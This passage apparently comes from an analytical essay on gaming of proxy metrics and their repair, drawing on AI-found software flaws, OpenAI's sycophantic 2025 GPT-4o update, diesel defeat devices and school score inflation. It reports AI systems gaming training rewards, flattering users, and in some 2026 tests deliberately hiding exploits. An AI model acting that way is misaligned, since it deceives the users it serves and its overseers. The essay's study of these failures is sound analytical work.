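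Critics think even the published totals make the project look better than it is. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details, and he called the data "fishy" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 11,813 new candidate flaws between 8 September and 2 November and only 15 new fixes.

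That last number comes from a ledger of individual findings, which Anthropic updates rarely and in bulk. The company's dashboard listed 421 patches in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 629 in November. The German site KIberblick compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found that only part of the criticism holds up. It also points out that neither count includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Even with 629 patches, the models produced more than 50 candidates for every patch.

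Repairs went much faster when the people who found the flaws also owned the code. In the first three weeks of a commercial scanning tool, companies used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source programme. Anthropic says this is because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, likewise found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview.

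Whoever runs a metric centrally can close exploits more easily. An AI developer, for example, can fix one in its own training environment without persuading a volunteer or waiting for thousands of organizations to install the fix. But people were slow to check the findings, and that could still hold developers back. Tools like BenchJack let a developer generate candidate exploits by the thousand, but if a person has to confirm each one, finding them faster mostly lengthens the queue of exploits waiting to be checked.

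### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Even slow patching would eventually succeed if each fix brought the designer closer to the last flaw. Security researchers have debated for two decades whether it does. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear improvement in software quality from patching. He could not rule out from his data that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods, as we would expect if the program had too many flaws for patching to noticeably reduce their number.

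*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62 percent were already present when the study began. The study found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports of these older flaws fell, which supports the view that code becomes more secure with age. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs became more secure over time, but that today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

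New code therefore keeps adding flaws while people remove the old ones. Ozment and Schechter measured up to 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of code added or changed in a version. At that rate, a version with 300,000 new or changed lines would bring about ten reported flaws, and more as people kept looking. If new code adds $a$ flaws a year and people remove a fraction $r$ of the existing flaws each year, the number of flaws settles at $a/r$, where additions equal removals. With ten new flaws a year and a removal rate of 20 percent, that number is 50. Doubling the removal rate halves it to 25, and it reaches zero only if the code stops changing.

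Many metrics keep changing, like software under development. A benchmark with fixed tasks may run out of exploits, but developers keep adding harder tasks to many benchmarks, and each new task can introduce a flaw.

A falling count of discoveries doesn't prove that the supply is running out, either, since people may be looking less. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla the number of people who fixed flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The count also depends on how good the searchers are. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The work with Mythos Preview found the 271 flaws two releases later. New code could hardly account for most of that difference, so earlier searches had probably missed flaws that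 were already there.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts this pattern, in which a better searcher finds many flaws where another saw few left. But the Firefox comparison does not show that skill made the difference, because Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time, and Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. OpenBSD is a similar case. According to mejba.me, a personal blog, the Glasswing partners found a flaw in its networking code that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, which include most of the years that *Milk or Wine* studied.

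The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 within their reach. If only five are the same, there are about 2,000. VulnCheck reports that the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 within two months, and it had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to report or fix them first. The rise may mean that several searchers are working through the same pool of flaws, or only that Anthropic's own list contained repeats. AI models with similar training would also find the same flaws even if many others remained.

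A finite supply of exploits helps the designer only if the designer finds them before the optimizer does. Mozilla had a better searcher before attackers did, so it patched most of the flaws it found before attackers could use them. Attackers could have done serious damage with the same 271 flaws.

### Four days of flattery

AI developers rarely publish the dates needed to measure how long they take to find and fix a gamed proxy. OpenAI did so after it withdrew a 2025 update to ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users.

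On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later concluded that the added signal had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this tendency.

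By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company went from release to full reversal in roughly four days, taking two to recognize the problem and two to undo it.

Four days is quick compared with the 43 days that organizations take to fix a flaw under attack, mainly because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model and had an earlier version ready. The changed instructions were a spot patch that took effect within hours, and returning to the old version took the update out of use while the company worked on a better fix. At ChatGPT's scale, a bad update still does a lot of damage in four days. To use invented numbers, if users held 100 million conversations a day and the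 update spoiled one in 100, four days would mean 4 million spoiled conversations, and each hour saved would have prevented about 42,000.

OpenAI took two days to recognise the problem and two days to repair it, and the time to recognise it is more informative. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the flattery must have appeared in a great many conversations within minutes of release. But OpenAI's usual tests had looked good before launch, and a small group of trial users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch check for sycophancy, so it relied on the positive results. In the model, $q$ was low even though everyone could see the behaviour, because the people who received the flattery often rated it highly and the company's measurements came from those ratings.

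Restoring the old version also fixed the problem only for this update. It didn't remove the incentive to please, and in 2026 sycophancy was still one of the failures Anthropic's automated researchers set out to fix.

### Where security is a poor guide

Attackers pick their targets and may keep a flaw secret until it's worth using, which is one reason they attack so few of the flaws that become public. Google saw attacks on only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. An AI system in training usually has no such plan. It uses a rewarded exploit as soon as it finds one and keeps using it, so its developer can't assume that most flaws will go unused. But repeated use also leaves many traces, which give the developer a good chance of noticing the exploit. Models become more like attackers when they deliberately hide what they do, as some did in tests during 2026.

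A security flaw is easier to recognize than a gamed goal. An outside expert can usually reproduce it, and a program that lets a stranger log in as the administrator is broken regardless of what its users want. Assessments still often differ. In one comparison, Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

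When a system games a goal, people can disagree about what the goal should be. Whether a warm answer to an anxious user is kindness or flattery depends on what people want from the system, and an outside firm can't settle that by reproducing the answer. Somebody has to decide what the target is before anyone can confirm the exploit or write the fix. The security figures on repair times therefore probably understate how long that work would take for most metrics.

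## Car emissions rules from laboratory tests to road tests

People rarely dispute the target of car emissions rules, which is less pollution in the air. Much of governments' effort goes into nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog, and that diesel engines produce in large amounts. For decades, regulators used the amount of NOx a vehicle or engine gave off during a fixed laboratory test as a proxy for its emissions on the road. Manufacturers needed a low figure in the test but had reasons to accept a higher one on the road, because controlling NOx can increase fuel use, wear out parts or use up a fluid that the owner has to refill. Regulators have been repairing this proxy since the 1990s.

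### How software recognizes a test

In the laboratory, a technician puts the car's driven wheels on rollers and follows a prescribed curve of speed against time while instruments collect the exhaust. Every car follows the same curve so that officials can compare the results, which also makes the test easy to recognize. The old European cycle lasted 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 kilometres, the first kilometre in about 195 seconds. An engine's control software already tracks time and distance, so a programmer only has to store the curve and check the car's progress against it to detect the test.

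In rough outline, Volkswagen's software for one generation of European diesels kept the engine in its clean mode while the distance covered stayed within a narrow band around a stored curve of distance over time. Once the car left the band, the engine switched to a dirtier mode. If the band is 5 percent wide on either side, a car on the test rollers has covered between 0.96 and 1.06 kilometres after 195 seconds. A driver who has waited at a red light may have covered only 0.8 kilometres, so the engine runs in the dirtier mode for the rest of the trip.

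A car's software can recognize a laboratory test by many other clues, such as a steering wheel that hardly turns, a warm room, and a known test length. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, traces the opportunity for cheating to the tests' standard form and to regulators' practice of measuring only tailpipe emissions without examining the software. A ban on one way of recognizing the test is a spot patch, because it leaves all the others available.

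### The truck engines of 1998

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested heavy diesel engines by simulating stop-and-go city driving. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the engines went into a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds and produced more pollution. According to the EPA, seven companies had sold 1.3 million engines with such "defeat devices", its term for equipment that lets an engine pass the test and then turns down the emission controls. The engines emitted up to three times the current level of NOx.

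Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, said the companies had programmed the engine "so that it knew when it was being tested", according to Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*. The manufacturers, who made 95 percent of the country's heavy diesel engines, denied breaking any law. They also claimed that the agency had known about the matter, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. The companies signed agreements without a trial, so no court settled the question. In its agreement with the EPA, Detroit Diesel denies the violations.

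The agreements of 22 October 1998 required a penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest civil penalty in US environmental law, and total spending of more than $1 billion, according to EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*. DieselNet reported that at least $850 million of this would go to cleaner new engines and rebuilding old ones. The companies also had to halve the NOx from new engines within months and meet the 2004 standards by October 2002, 15 months early. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel later asked for more time, and a federal court refused in September 2002.

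Changing the measurement mattered more than tightening the limit, because a tighter limit does little good if the engine can still detect the test. By 2011, heavy diesel engines had to pass the original laboratory test, a second laboratory test, and tests in real use on the road (Music, 2011, *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method*). Manufacturers run many of the road tests themselves, and EPA publishes the results with confidential business information removed, as in its *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*.

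Cummins, one of the seven companies, faced another defeat device case a quarter of a century later. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024) reports that the company agreed to a $1.675 billion settlement and that more than 600,000 Ram pickup trucks faced recall. The settlement was about twenty times the 1998 penalty for the whole industry. The EPA said it had found the devices through tests it introduced after the Volkswagen scandal.

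### Three cars and a set of portable instruments

Volkswagen's cheating came to light because researchers measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organization, wanted to know how diesel cars sold in the United States performed in real driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), a team at West Virginia University, recall first being in contact with the ICCT in November 2012. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

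Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used on-board instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also ran two of the cars through the official test in its laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

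| Car | NOx control | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Broken equipment probably did not cause the high emissions, since the cars reported no faults and two of them passed in the laboratory. The researchers had also started every road test with a warm engine, which normally lowers NOx. Over nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged 0.26 g/km of NOx, about 16 times its laboratory figure. Yet it met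 the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, so its hardware could control NOx. For comparison, car C, also a diesel, stayed within the limit on most roads.

Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars. They had found a discrepancy, and others established its cause. On 18 September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that about 482,000 cars were involved. A second notice in November covered larger engines, and the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 vehicles. On the road, the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the larger ones up to nine times.

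The patch cycle was long. The first of these cars were 2009 models, the road tests appeared in May 2014, and the accusation came 16 months later. In January 2017 the authorities approved the first modifications for cars already on the road. They rejected one of Volkswagen's proposals that September and were still approving others in July 2018. If 482,000 cars each covered 20,000 kilometres a year at 20 times the limit, each would emit about 16 kilograms of NOx a year more than the law allowed. Together they would emit nearly 8,000 tonnes of excess NOx for every year that the test went unrepaired.

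Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, in addition to multi-billion-dollar settlements over the cars. The EPA's more useful response for later cases came a week after the first notice, when it told carmakers that it would screen for defeat devices and reserved the right to test cars under any conditions drivers might reasonably meet. Software that recognizes one published curve does not help a carmaker pass a test whose form it doesn't know beforehand. Even so, when the ICCT (2020) reviewed what Americans still needed to learn about real-world emissions, it included whether any defeat devices remained unidentified.

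### Cars that had no need to recognize the test

The Volkswagen case led European governments to investigate other carmakers. According to a University of Michigan account, Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times that limit.

The carmakers mostly did not hide what their cars were doing. European law banned defeat devices but made an exception for engine protection and vehicle safety, and the companies said their software fell under it. Such an exception is reasonable in some cases, such as when a car strains to climb a mountain, but a designer can stretch it to cover most driving.

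ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes road and laboratory tests of two Mercedes-Benz C-Class diesels. Both cars cut NOx mainly by sending some exhaust back into the engine and by treating exhaust with urea. The ICCT found that both methods weakened when the air was around 12 °C. Exhaust recirculation also depended on engine temperature, and urea treatment depended on something that built up after the engine started, such as time, distance or the amount of urea used. The ICCT called these conditions potential triggers because a test from outside can't prove why a programmer chose them.

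A car that runs cleanly only in warm air and for a limited time passes without detecting the test, because the laboratory is warm and the test is short. This is the nearest unblocked strategy to storing the test's curve. The ICCT (2015) observed that Volkswagen had crossed the line from exploiting legal loopholes to breaking the law, but that the larger problem was the testing system. New European diesels had become much cleaner in official tests but not on the road.

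### The test moves onto the road

European officials had begun redesigning the emissions test before the scandal. A Commission working group was already planning road tests for new models, and its members supplied most of the European data for the ICCT's (2014) analysis of 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, which covered more than 6,400 kilometres. The scandal gave the plan much more political support.

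From September 2017, new models had to pass both a laboratory test and a road test. The laboratory test used a new cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster than the old one and leaves the technician less freedom. In the road test, known as the real-driving emissions test, a driver takes the car onto city, country and motorway roads for 90 to 120 minutes with portable instruments on the back. Traffic and weather differ each time, so there is no fixed curve for the software to match.

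The law allowed a margin in road tests by multiplying the laboratory limit, which is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for a diesel car, by a "conformity factor".

| New models from | Factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.5, later 1.43 | 120 mg/km, later 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The official reasons for the factors were that portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones and that carmakers needed time to adapt. Critics objected that the factors let cars emit twice the limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged them in court and won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned that judgment in 2022 on procedural grounds. Still, even a lenient road test was harder for some cars to pass than the laboratory test. A diesel that passed in the laboratory but emitted 480 mg/km on the road, six times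 the limit, would have had to cut its road emissions by 65 percent to meet a factor of 2.1.

Roadside remote sensing provides a separate check by sending a beam across the lane and measuring the exhaust of each car that drives through it, so carmakers can't prepare for it. Surveys in European cities have found far less NOx from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier generations. The remaining weak spots are mostly conditions the road test doesn't cover, such as very cold weather, hard acceleration and old or tampered-with exhaust systems. The test has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car has to be clean only within them. Even so, a designer gains much less by letting emissions rise outside those limits, because most driving falls inside them.

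### The official fuel figure

The road test covered NOx, but the official figure for carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises in proportion to fuel burned, still came from the laboratory. The EU's CO2 targets for carmakers depended on that figure. The ICCT compared official fuel consumption with drivers' own records and found that the gap grew steadily under the old cycle, with real consumption about 9 percent higher for new cars in 2001 and about 42 percent higher in 2015.

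Carmakers could do most of this without illegal software. They could test a car with a fully charged battery, so that the engine did not have to run the alternator, or choose favourable tyres and equipment. The average official value for new European cars fell from about 170 g/km of CO2 in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, a cut of 29 percent. With real emissions 9 percent above the official value in 2001 and 42 percent above it in 2015, the real average would have fallen from about 185 to 170 g/km, a cut of 8 percent.

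The WLTP closed many of these loopholes, and the gap dropped to about 8 percent for cars registered in 2018. The ICCT found that it had risen to about 14 percent by 2022. It grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with 2.4 points a year under the old cycle. The European Commission, using fuel meters inside the cars, reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20 percent more fuel than their official values. Both sources found a gap, but its size is less certain because they measured different cars in different ways.

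The change of test also gave carmakers a temporary reason to declare high emissions. The EU had set its 2025 target as a 15 percent cut from a 2021 starting point, which depended on each maker's own WLTP values, so a company that declared high values at the start would have less to cut later. For example, if its cars really emit 115 g/km and it declares 120, its 2025 target is 102 g/km instead of about 98. Reaching 102 from 115 takes a cut of only about 11 percent.

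In 2018 the Commission compared declared values with values measured in the same tests and found that the declared ones were about 4.5 percent higher on average. It then changed the rules so that measured values would set the starting point, years before manufacturers could have benefited from the difference. Officials could find the problem early because they had both sets of values and knew how the formula rewarded a gap between them.

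### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can drive on its battery or on fuel, so its official CO2 value depends on how much of its driving the rules assume to be electric. The test measures the car in both modes and weights the results:

$$\text{official value} = u \times C_{\text{battery}} + (1 - u) \times C_{\text{fuel}},$$

where $u$, the utility factor, is the assumed share of distance with the battery in use. The rules give a higher $u$ to cars with a longer electric range.

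If a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on fuel, and the rules assume 80 percent electric driving, its official value is 30 g/km. If its owner drives only 30 percent on electricity, it emits 105 g/km, which is 3.5 times as much. In its 2024 data, the Commission also found that plug-in hybrids emitted on average about 3.5 times their official values. Many drivers rarely plugged them in, especially those with company cars whose employers paid for the fuel.

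This can happen without anyone cheating in the test. The official value includes a guess about how much people drive on electricity, and carmakers benefit from that guess when they sell hybrids to drivers who have little reason to charge them. A better test drive would not help, because the error arises after the sale. The EU decided to lower the assumed electric share in two steps, the first for new models from 2025 and the second scheduled for 2027. In the example, a share of 50 percent would raise the official value from 30 to 75 g/km, still below the owner's 105. Regulators can keep correcting the share now that fuel meters in the cars show how people use them.

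### Who gains

The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee studied who benefits when carmakers game their fuel ratings. Gaming hurts buyers by misleading them about running costs. But it is cheaper for the carmaker than real improvements, and competition passes some of the saving on in lower prices. In simulations based on the European market, the lower prices outweighed the bad information under a wide range of assumptions, so buyers gained on average even when they believed the misleading ratings, though the extra CO2 harmed everyone.

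The result depends on a model of the market and concerns fuel ratings, not NOx. If it is roughly right, though, the people closest to the exploit have little reason to complain. They are even less likely to notice excess NOx, since drivers can't smell whether a car emits half the limit or twenty times the limit. In the earlier model of notice and repair, the chance of noticing each use was close to zero until somebody deliberately measured the exhaust, and millions more journeys hardly raised it.

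### A monitor in every car

The EU's newest rules, Euro 7, put part of the measurement inside the car. They are set out in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) and took effect for new models of cars and vans on 29 November 2026. Models already on sale have another year, as Libnanews' *Euro 7* explains. NOx limits stay at 60 mg/km for petrol cars and 80 for diesels, but the tests cover a wider range of conditions. These include temperatures up to 45 °C, stop-start traffic and short journeys, according to Auto Express' *Euro 7 car emissions standard in force next week*. Emission controls must also last for 10 years and 200,000 kilometres, twice the previous requirement. The rules now cover particles from brakes and tyres too (ICCT, 2024).

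On-board monitoring is the larger change. Sensors can now estimate a car's NOx emissions continuously, but particles are harder to measure and require a check on the filter instead. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025) is based on this difference and sets out how the monitors must work, how they warn the driver and how officials test them.

Fakti's *The End of Non-Functioning Emissions Systems*, a Bulgarian news report, describes what happens when a monitor finds a fault that needs repair. The driver gets a warning, which becomes permanent after 1,400 kilometres. If the fault remains after 2,400 kilometres, the car restricts its engine at the next monitored journey. Depending on the maker, the car may allow only 20 more starts, allow one more tank of fuel, not start after refuelling or lock the filler flap. A hybrid may continue on its battery.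 After the repair, the car must run for up to 400 kilometres to confirm that the fault has gone. If the fault comes back, the restriction returns and may allow only three starts.

This should cut the time it takes to get broken or tampered-with cars fixed from years to weeks. A driver who covers 1,000 kilometres a month would reach the restriction in about ten weeks. But a faulty sensor could also disable a clean car. If 1 percent of 10 million monitored cars had a false alarm each year, 100,000 owners would have to arrange a repair or risk losing use of the engine.

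However, monitoring is less independent than a road test because the carmaker supplies the sensors and writes the software that reads them. A company could try to make the monitor read low, so the rules also cover manipulation, and officials still need to compare a car's own readings with portable instruments and remote sensing. Euro 7 has been in force too briefly for anyone to know whether the monitors will be accurate.

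### What counts as a defeat device

Courts are still deciding what the old ban on defeat devices meant. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which applied full emission control only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device, because ordinary European weather is often colder. In England, about 1.6 million people brought claims against diesel manufacturers. They alleged that almost every diesel approved under the standards in force from about 2009 to 2016 had an illegal device, according to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026).

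On 10 July 2026, the High Court judge in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) adopted a narrow definition of a defeat device. Such a device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Evidence that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. She declined to follow several rulings of the Court of Justice, as Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* points out, so software that is illegal in the EU may be lawful in Britain.

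The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from five lead manufacturers. Three vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, had prohibited devices. The judge said, however, that the Mercedes device had not made the emission controls less effective, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). She added that under a broader definition most of the allegations would still fail, but each lead manufacturer would have had at least one prohibited device.

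According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the July ruling binds the parties in all 13 group actions. The article predicts that the claimants will argue that a compliant car would have cost more than theirs did, which is close to Reynaert and Sallee's point that buyers share in the savings from gaming. The High Court scheduled a trial on compensation for October 2026. Lawyers for some of the owners plan to ask the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge the ruling, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

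### Which repairs held

| Repair | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements over truck engines, 1998 | Penalties and tighter limits, with road tests later | Volkswagen's first cheating cars 11 years later, and Cummins again by 2024 |
| EPA screening, 2015 | Tests that carmakers can't predict | Exposed the Cummins pickups |
| European road test, 2017 | Measurement on public roads | Still working after nine years, with gaps outside the test conditions |
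| WLTP for fuel use, 2017 | A better laboratory test | Gap up from 8 to 14 percent in four years |
| Measured CO2 starting point, 2018 | Measured values in place of declared ones | Closed the exploit before it paid |
| Lower electric share for hybrids, 2025 | A more realistic assumption | Too early to judge |

The road test is the clearest success on the remaining hack rate. Before it, roughly nine in ten of the diesels that governments tested broke the limit on the road. No one has since reported such a widespread discrepancy among models approved under the new test. Volkswagen's penalties also contributed by frightening other companies, as did better exhaust treatment and many buyers' decision to give up diesel. But fuel use, which was still measured in the laboratory, makes a useful comparison because the same companies faced the same scandal over the same years. The gap between laboratory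 and road fuel use began to widen again.

Defeat devices were banned in both the United States and Europe while Volkswagen sold its cars. To enforce the ban, someone had to suspect a car, find the relevant software and establish what it was for, and the manufacturer could reply that it protected the engine. In the English case, all sides agreed that the sample cars did not have to meet the laboratory limit outside the laboratory, so high emissions on the road were not a breach in themselves. The road test made them a breach. An official now only has to compare the reading with the limit, and the carmaker has to pass the test before selling any cars.

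The harm before each repair was large because regulators mostly looked for exploits after millions of people had bought the cars. Recalls then took years, and some of those cars are still on the road. The road test let regulators find exploits when approving a car. Blocked legitimate work is the hardest of the three yardsticks to measure here. A strict road limit makes some legitimate designs too expensive, and Auto Express cites the Honda Civic Type R and Audi RS 3 as models that have already left the market with Euro 7 approaching. Whether their loss counts as blocked legitimate work depends on how clean they were on the road, and the NOx limits themselves had not changed.

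## Reforms of school accountability measures

Governments in the United States and England have for decades published each school's exam results and used them to reward, punish or close schools. The target is knowledge of a whole subject, the proxy is the score on one exam, and the optimizers are teachers, head teachers and local officials. Exams measure learning only indirectly, through a child's answers to a set of questions, and a different set may give a different result.

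### How scores rise without more learning

Suppose a mathematics course covers 100 skills and the state test covers the same 40 every year. A pupil who knows 20 of the tested skills and 30 of the untested ones scores 50 percent. Her teacher then drops ten untested skills and spends the time on ten tested ones. She now knows 30 tested skills and 20 untested ones, so she scores 75 percent but still knows only 50 skills. This is *score inflation*, a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know. If the state later adopts a test that draws on all 100 skills, she will score 50 percent again and her school will seem to have declined sharply.

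Test scores can inflate without cheating. Daniel Koretz, who has studied score inflation since the 1980s, argued in Education Week (2008) that scores will inflate even on a test that matches the curriculum perfectly if teachers neglect other important material. Teachers can do this only when they can predict the content, format or style of that year's test, and they usually can. Cheating adds to the problem. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that it occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

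To detect score inflation, researchers compare gains on a high-stakes test with gains on a low-stakes test of the same subject. In the United States, the low-stakes test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils. Teachers have no reason to coach for it because their jobs don't depend on the results, and coaching would be hard because each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions. Researchers state gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

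The difference between the gains on the accountability test and the gains on a test that doesn't count estimates the score inflation, provided that both tests cover roughly the same subject. Pupils may try less hard on the test that doesn't count, but this does not affect the gains if their effort stays the same from year to year.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district that took part on condition of anonymity. In 1987 the district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table gives the typical school's score as a grade equivalent, where 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

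| Test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (its last year in use) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 (its first year) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test, given again in 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

When the test changed, mathematics scores fell by half a school year, but they were back at the old level three years later. By then, performance on the old test had slipped by about four months. Coaching had probably inflated the 1986 scores too, so pupils in 1990 did not necessarily know less than those in 1986. The new test removed that inflation, and within three years the schools had built up more. Reading scores never recovered, so scores don't always rebound after a test changes.

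Part of the 1987 drop in scores occurred because the publisher had set the new test's averages more recently, against stronger pupils. To allow for this, Koretz and his colleagues rescored the old test against newer averages. Roughly 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, and in mathematics the typical pupil ranked at the 67th percentile on the district's test and at the 51st on the old one. To check whether pupils had made less effort on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave another group a parallel version of the district's test, also without consequences. Those scores came within one grade-equivalent month of the official ones.

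In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, the testing researcher Richard Phelps calls the evidence that high stakes cause score inflation "less than abundant" and puts more of the blame on lax test security. He also objects that nobody can identify the district or the tests in this study. The 1991 results were preliminary and came from one district, but better evidence has since come from two states whose tests are named.

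### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky tried a redesign. From 1992 its new state test, KIRIS, asked pupils for written answers, in the hope that preparing for it would amount to good teaching. The state designed it to measure skills similar to those on NAEP, so the two sets of scores should have moved more or less together. They did not, as Koretz and Sheila Barron showed in 1998. Texas, which used a mostly multiple-choice test known as TAAS, had the same problem, according to Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*

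| State, grade and subject | Period | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 4th-grade reading | 1992–94 | About 0.75 | None |
| Kentucky, 4th-grade mathematics | 1992–96 | About 0.6 | About 0.2 |
| Texas, 4th-grade reading | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

Kentucky's reading score on NAEP fell slightly between 1992 and 1994, Koretz told Education Week (2008). In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed gains on the state test much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improvements in knowledge or skills.

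Kentucky's pupils did improve later, scoring higher in reading on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that a federal study found the gain statistically significant even after allowing for pupils whom schools had left out of the test. But scores on a state test introduced in 2011–12 also drifted away from those on an outside test, according to *Are Kentucky’s KPREP tests starting to inflate*, an analysis from an advocacy think tank. The difference between the two grew from 5 points to 14 in three years in eighth-grade reading, but by only one point in mathematics.

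Score inflation in Texas also distorted comparisons between groups of pupils. On TAAS, the gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially, and by 1998 it was about half the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly. Klein and his colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more class time practicing for the test. Texas published each year's questions after the test, and the next year's test was much the same. Some pupils also answered nearly every question correctly, so TAAS could not measure how far ahead they were, which would narrow the gap.

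The researchers then gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. The three tests' correlations with the schools' TAAS results ranged from −0.07 to 0.21, so a high TAAS average in these schools was almost no help in predicting how a school would do on another test. The 20 schools all came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample.

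The RAND report appeared two weeks before the presidential election of 2000, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts it with an earlier RAND study that had praised Texas's gains on NAEP. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and his colleagues asked whether the gains on TAAS were believable. Texas's fourth-graders improved on NAEP mathematics by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than fourth-graders nationwide, but the gains on TAAS were much larger.

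### Pupils near the pass mark

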